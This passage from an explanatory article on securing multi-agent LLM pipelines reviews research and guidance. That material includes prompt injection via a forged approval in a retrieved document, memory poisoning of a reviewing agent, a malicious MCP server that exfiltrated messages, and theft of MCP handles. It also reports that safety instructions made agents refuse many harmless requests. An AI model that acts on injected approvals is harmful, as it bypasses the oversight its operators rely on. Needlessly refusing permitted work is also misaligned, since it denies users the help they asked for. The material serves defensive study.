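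This would probably stop the unwanted purchase of 10 shares, because the user would see an order they hadn't placed. It works less well when the person has no independent knowledge of the facts, as with the doctor who sees "penicillin allergy ruled out". OWASP lists this as a separate problem, in which polished explanations lead people to approve harmful actions. People also become careless when they have to approve many harmless requests, so it makes sense to require approval only for actions that could do serious damage or are hard to undo.

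An old approval can cover more than the person intended. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that an approved MCP server can often change what it does or which data it uses without a new approval. In one demonstration it cites, a malicious server appeared harmless at installation and later changed its behaviour. No new approval was required after the change, and the server led an agent to expose WhatsApp messages.

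### Logs that keep the whole chain

Logs rarely stop an attack, but investigators need them to explain it afterwards. For each message, the log should record the text, the sender, the permission used and a link to the message that prompted it. The agents must not be able to edit the log. An investigator could then trace the supplier's new address from the executor back to the letter.

The NSA found that many MCP systems keep no logs or record only minimal operational data. It recommends recording actions so that their sequence can be traced across sessions, with alerts for events such as repeated authorization failures. A complete log would collect sensitive data in one place, including every patient record that one agent sent another, so access to it needs limits too.

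A full log shows what the model had read before it answered. That is usually enough to find the suspicious document, but the log can't show which sentence in it changed the answer.

### What contained a compromised reviewer

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested how much signed tokens and a policy check help when a reviewing agent fails. Their system has four agents, built with LangGraph:

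- The Supervisor, an ordinary program, passes each task along in a fixed order.
- The Researcher retrieves and summarises documents.
- The Validator approves or rejects the task.
- The Executor carries out approved tasks on a database.

The database held the details of 1,000 emails from the energy company Enron, so the researchers could see whether an attack changed anything. They wrote 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, and ran each with three random seeds, which gave 108 safe and 72 unsafe trials per condition.

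Two measures separate a failed review from a harmful result. The unsafe action rate (UAR) is the share of unsafe tasks that reach execution:

UAR = unsafe tasks executed / all unsafe tasks

The judgment bypass rate (JBR) is the share of unsafe tasks under attack in which the attacker gets past the Validator's review:

JBR = unsafe tasks where the review was skipped or bypassed / all unsafe tasks under attack

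A JBR of 100% with a UAR of 0% means that the reviewer failed every time and something else prevented the harm.

The team tried two attacks. In the first, which they call memory poisoning, they replaced the Validator with a compromised routine that forged an approval for every task. In the second, the Researcher retrieved a document that falsely claimed the task already had approval, and a working Validator read the Researcher's summary.

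| Attack | Token and policy check | UAR | JBR | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Memory poisoning | On | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forged approval in a document | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Forged approval in a document | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |

With poisoned memory, the outside checks reduced the number of unsafe trials that executed from all 72 to none. The reviewer remained compromised throughout. Its JBR of 100% follows from the design, because the replacement routine never asked a model to review anything. For the same reason, no safe tasks were blocked in these trials.

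The attacker in these trials had the secret key used to sign approvals. To find out which check contained the attack, Safin and colleagues ran the 60 tasks once with only the signed token and once with only the policy check. The signed token alone gave the same result as no protection, while the policy check alone was as effective as both checks together. They conclude that a signature attests to where an approval came from but does not establish that the action is permitted.

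This result is almost unavoidable, because anyone with the key can produce a valid signature. It still matters for companies that rely on signed messages and store the keys where agents can reach them. Signatures should still help most against an attacker without the key, a case the researchers did not test.

A policy check depends on having a correct policy. In the main test, the policy matched the labels that Safin and colleagues used to score the tasks, so the 0% UAR shows only that the software enforced the right answers it was given. The researchers then repeated the attacks with a separate policy, a handwritten list of which actions may use which data, and the UAR was again 0%.

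The handwritten policy used only the proposed action and the kinds of data involved, and it matched the labels on all 60 tasks. So no unsafe task in the test had the same action and kinds of data as a safe one. The supplier's false address would look the same as a genuine update under this policy, so a company shouldn't expect 0% for attacks of that kind.

### A forged approval that blocked honest work

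The fabricated approval in the document never got an unsafe task through, but it led the Validator to reject safe tasks as well, 49.1% of them with the outside checks on. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the company's work would have succeeded about half the time.

The figure was higher, at 59.3%, with the outside checks off, but the checks didn't cause the difference. They act only after the Validator has approved a task, so they can't reverse a rejection. The figures differ because the Validator's judgment varied between runs. Over the three seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the 49.1% figure is 28% to 70%.

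Safin and colleagues then added an Observer between the Researcher and the Validator. The Observer is another call to the same model, with instructions to remove claims that someone has already approved the task or that further review is unnecessary. It does not judge whether the task is safe, and it cannot approve or block anything.

With the Observer, the share of safe tasks blocked fell from 49.1% (53 of 108) to 7.4% (8 of 108). It removed the fabricated claim in 97.2% of attacked trials and removed nothing in a separate test on clean material.

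The JBR rose from 0% to 4.2% (3 of the 72 unsafe trials). Once the obvious forgery was gone, the Validator stopped rejecting tasks indiscriminately and occasionally approved an unsafe one. The policy check stopped all three unsafe tasks. It is sensible to use a model to reduce needless refusals and ordinary software to prevent harm when the model makes a mistake.

The fabricated claim was easy for the filter to detect because it contained explicit assertions of approval, confidence and a trustworthy source. A note written like an ordinary colleague's report, such as the false expert consensus in Sakib and colleagues' clinical tests, would probably be harder to detect. The filter study also used only one model, Gemma 4, in one arrangement of agents. The same group wrote the tasks and both policies, and an outside policy author might have defined safe and unsafe differently.

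### The cost of suspicious agents

The Validator's refusals illustrate a more general drawback, which Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured in *Multi-Agent Security Tax* using a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. The researchers sent a harmful message to one agent and checked whether the group went on to damage the laboratory. They separately tested whether agents would follow unusual but harmless requests.

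The study compared four defences, all of which change what the model reads but not what it can access. Two were general safety instructions. The other two were "vaccines", false memories of having handled a malicious message safely. The active version of each type also encouraged the agent to resist the spread of harmful messages, for example by warning other agents.

| Defence | Runs without damage | Harmless requests followed |
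|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

These are averages over five OpenAI models from 2024. Safety instructions made the groups about 11 percentage points more robust, but the agents followed far fewer harmless requests. The most extreme case was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which, with active instructions, avoided damage in every run but followed only 16.7% of harmless requests, down from 91.7%. A company that measured only damage would have missed this drop.

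The vaccines kept cooperation at its original level, so defences don't inevitably reduce it. Their protection was less reliable for individual models. The passive vaccine made no difference to GPT-4o mini, which avoided damage in only 50% of runs with or without it. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the safety instructions appeared to reduce robustness, though there were only 36 runs for each combination of model and defence.

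Compliance with odd requests is a rough measure of collaboration, since a good colleague may question some of them. Peigné and colleagues also acknowledge that they used simple attacks and defences. Their study doesn't compare these defences with limits outside the model. Such limits can block legitimate actions and need maintenance, but they don't require every agent to distrust its colleagues.

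### Permissions that depend on a trust score

An October 2026 proposal, Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, would make an agent's permissions rise and fall with its record. It responds to the finding by Xu and colleagues that models disclose more when their instructions describe the other party as trustworthy. An attacker can exploit a simple trust score by behaving well until it gets access. Nipu and colleagues therefore score five aspects, which they call layers, and let a failure in one reduce the others:

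1. Epistemic trust reflects whether the agent's statements are reliable.
2. Behavioural trust reflects whether it cooperates as expected.
3. Role trust reflects whether it keeps to its job.
4. Social trust concerns its accountability to others.
5. Institutional trust concerns governance.

Each score starts with a count of passed checks, a, and failed checks, b:

T = a / (a + b)

Old results gradually lose weight, and a failure can count more than a success. If a failure counts three times as much, an agent that passes 90% of its checks ends up with a score of 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.1) = 0.75, and one that passes 30% ends up with about 0.13.

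The next step reduces a layer's score when a layer it depends on is weak:

T̃_ℓ = T_ℓ × Π (1 − C_ℓk (1 − T_k))

T̃_ℓ is the reduced score of layer ℓ, and the product covers every lower layer k. C_ℓk measures how strongly layer ℓ depends on layer k, from 0 to 1. Suppose an agent scores 0.9 for behaviour and 0.3 for reliable statements, and the behaviour layer depends on the statement layer with a strength of 0.5. Its behaviour score falls to 0.9 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.585.

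The system then combines the reduced scores:

Φ = (Σ α_ℓ T̃_ℓ^p)^(1/p)

The weights α_ℓ add up to 1 and shift towards whichever layer has recently caused the most harm. The power p is negative, which pulls the result towards the weakest score. With only these two layers, equal weights and p = −6, the agent's combined score is about 0.34, compared with 0.6 for a plain average of its original scores.

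Finally, the system grants a permission c only if both of these conditions hold:

Φ ≥ θ_c, and T̃_ℓ ≥ θ_c,ℓ for every layer that c requires

θ_c is the minimum combined score for that permission, and θ_c,ℓ is the minimum for a particular layer. With a minimum of 0.55, the agent in the example would be refused even though its plain average would pass. The system repeats the calculation at every step and withdraws the permission if the score drops.

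Nipu and colleagues prove that an agent can't keep a high-risk permission through good behaviour alone once its epistemic score is low enough. The proof rests on three assumptions:

- Every layer has a check that gives a noisy but informative result.
- The designer knows how the layers depend on one another, and all higher layers depend on epistemic trust.
- Whoever deploys the system sets suitable minimum scores.

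Informative checks are the hardest requirement to meet because they depend on detecting when an agent starts to state falsehoods, which was not possible in most of the earlier attacks. In the supplier example, a check would have to catch the reader's error before the executor acted on it, even if the reader had a good record.

The evidence comes from a numerical simulation without language models. One simulated agent became unreliable but remained agreeable, and the system withdrew its permission after 3.1 steps on average. This is surprisingly fast, because at the published settings the agent's expected epistemic score would have fallen only from about 0.75 to about 0.7 by then. Its combined score was probably close to the minimum before it became unreliable. An honest agent in that position could lose its access after a few unlucky checks, and the published results don't include how often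 this would happen.

A trust score could still be useful on top of a fixed policy if it can only remove access. Using it to grant access would be riskier, because Abedini and colleagues showed that an attacker can deliberately earn a good score.

### What the standards and official guidance ask for

Many of these checks address risks on OWASP's list, published in December 2025. Microsoft summarises one entry as abusing delegated trust and inherited credentials, and another as spoofing, intercepting or manipulating messages between agents because of weak authentication or integrity checks. The list isn't binding, but organisations use it as a common vocabulary, and FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* refers to it within the framework for financial firms.

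A2A supports signed agent cards but leaves others to set the limits of a permission. Nipu and colleagues point out that both A2A and MCP provide a way to exchange limited permissions but don't specify which ones an agent should get.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has the most detailed rules. Its *Authorization* (2026), part of the July release, requires a server that uses authorization to accept only tokens issued for that server. Its *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server to pass a client's token on to another service, so the server has to obtain a separate token for that service. These rules make it harder for a server to use a client's access somewhere the client never intended.

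The rules on how much access a client gets are weaker. They recommend, but do not require, that clients request only the permissions they need and that issuers keep tokens short-lived. When a task needs more access, the client asks for a new token that combines its earlier permissions with the new ones, so an agent's access can grow during a long job.

The July release also removed sessions, the continuing connections in which a server remembered its client. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, points out that servers now have to check every request separately. Some information that used to belong to the session now travels in a short piece of text called a handle, which can appear in an agent's conversation. If a server accepts a handle from anyone who presents it, someone who steals the handle can use it. The server should verify that the handle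 belongs to the requester. Kale builds systems of this kind, and the title describes a risk when servers omit this check, not a reported theft.

Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the relationships MCP has to govern can span several systems and organisations. In *MCP’s Auth Hardening* (2026), which covers the draft version, the security vendor Tigera wrote that agent identity, delegation and audit remained outside the specification. Companies that want those checks have to build or buy them, and Tigera has a commercial interest in their doing so.

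The NSA's guidance identifies implicit trust between agents as a risk. It advises organisations to define trust boundaries, separate data from the systems that process it, choose MCP projects that are still maintained, and run servers locally where possible.

The NSA published this in May, before the July release. It complained that MCP set no requirements for how long tokens last or how systems replace them. The new rules recommend short-lived tokens and, for some clients, require issuers to replace the longer-lived tokens used to obtain them. Authorization is still optional, which the NSA also objected to, so a developer can release an MCP server that lets anyone in and still comply with the protocol.
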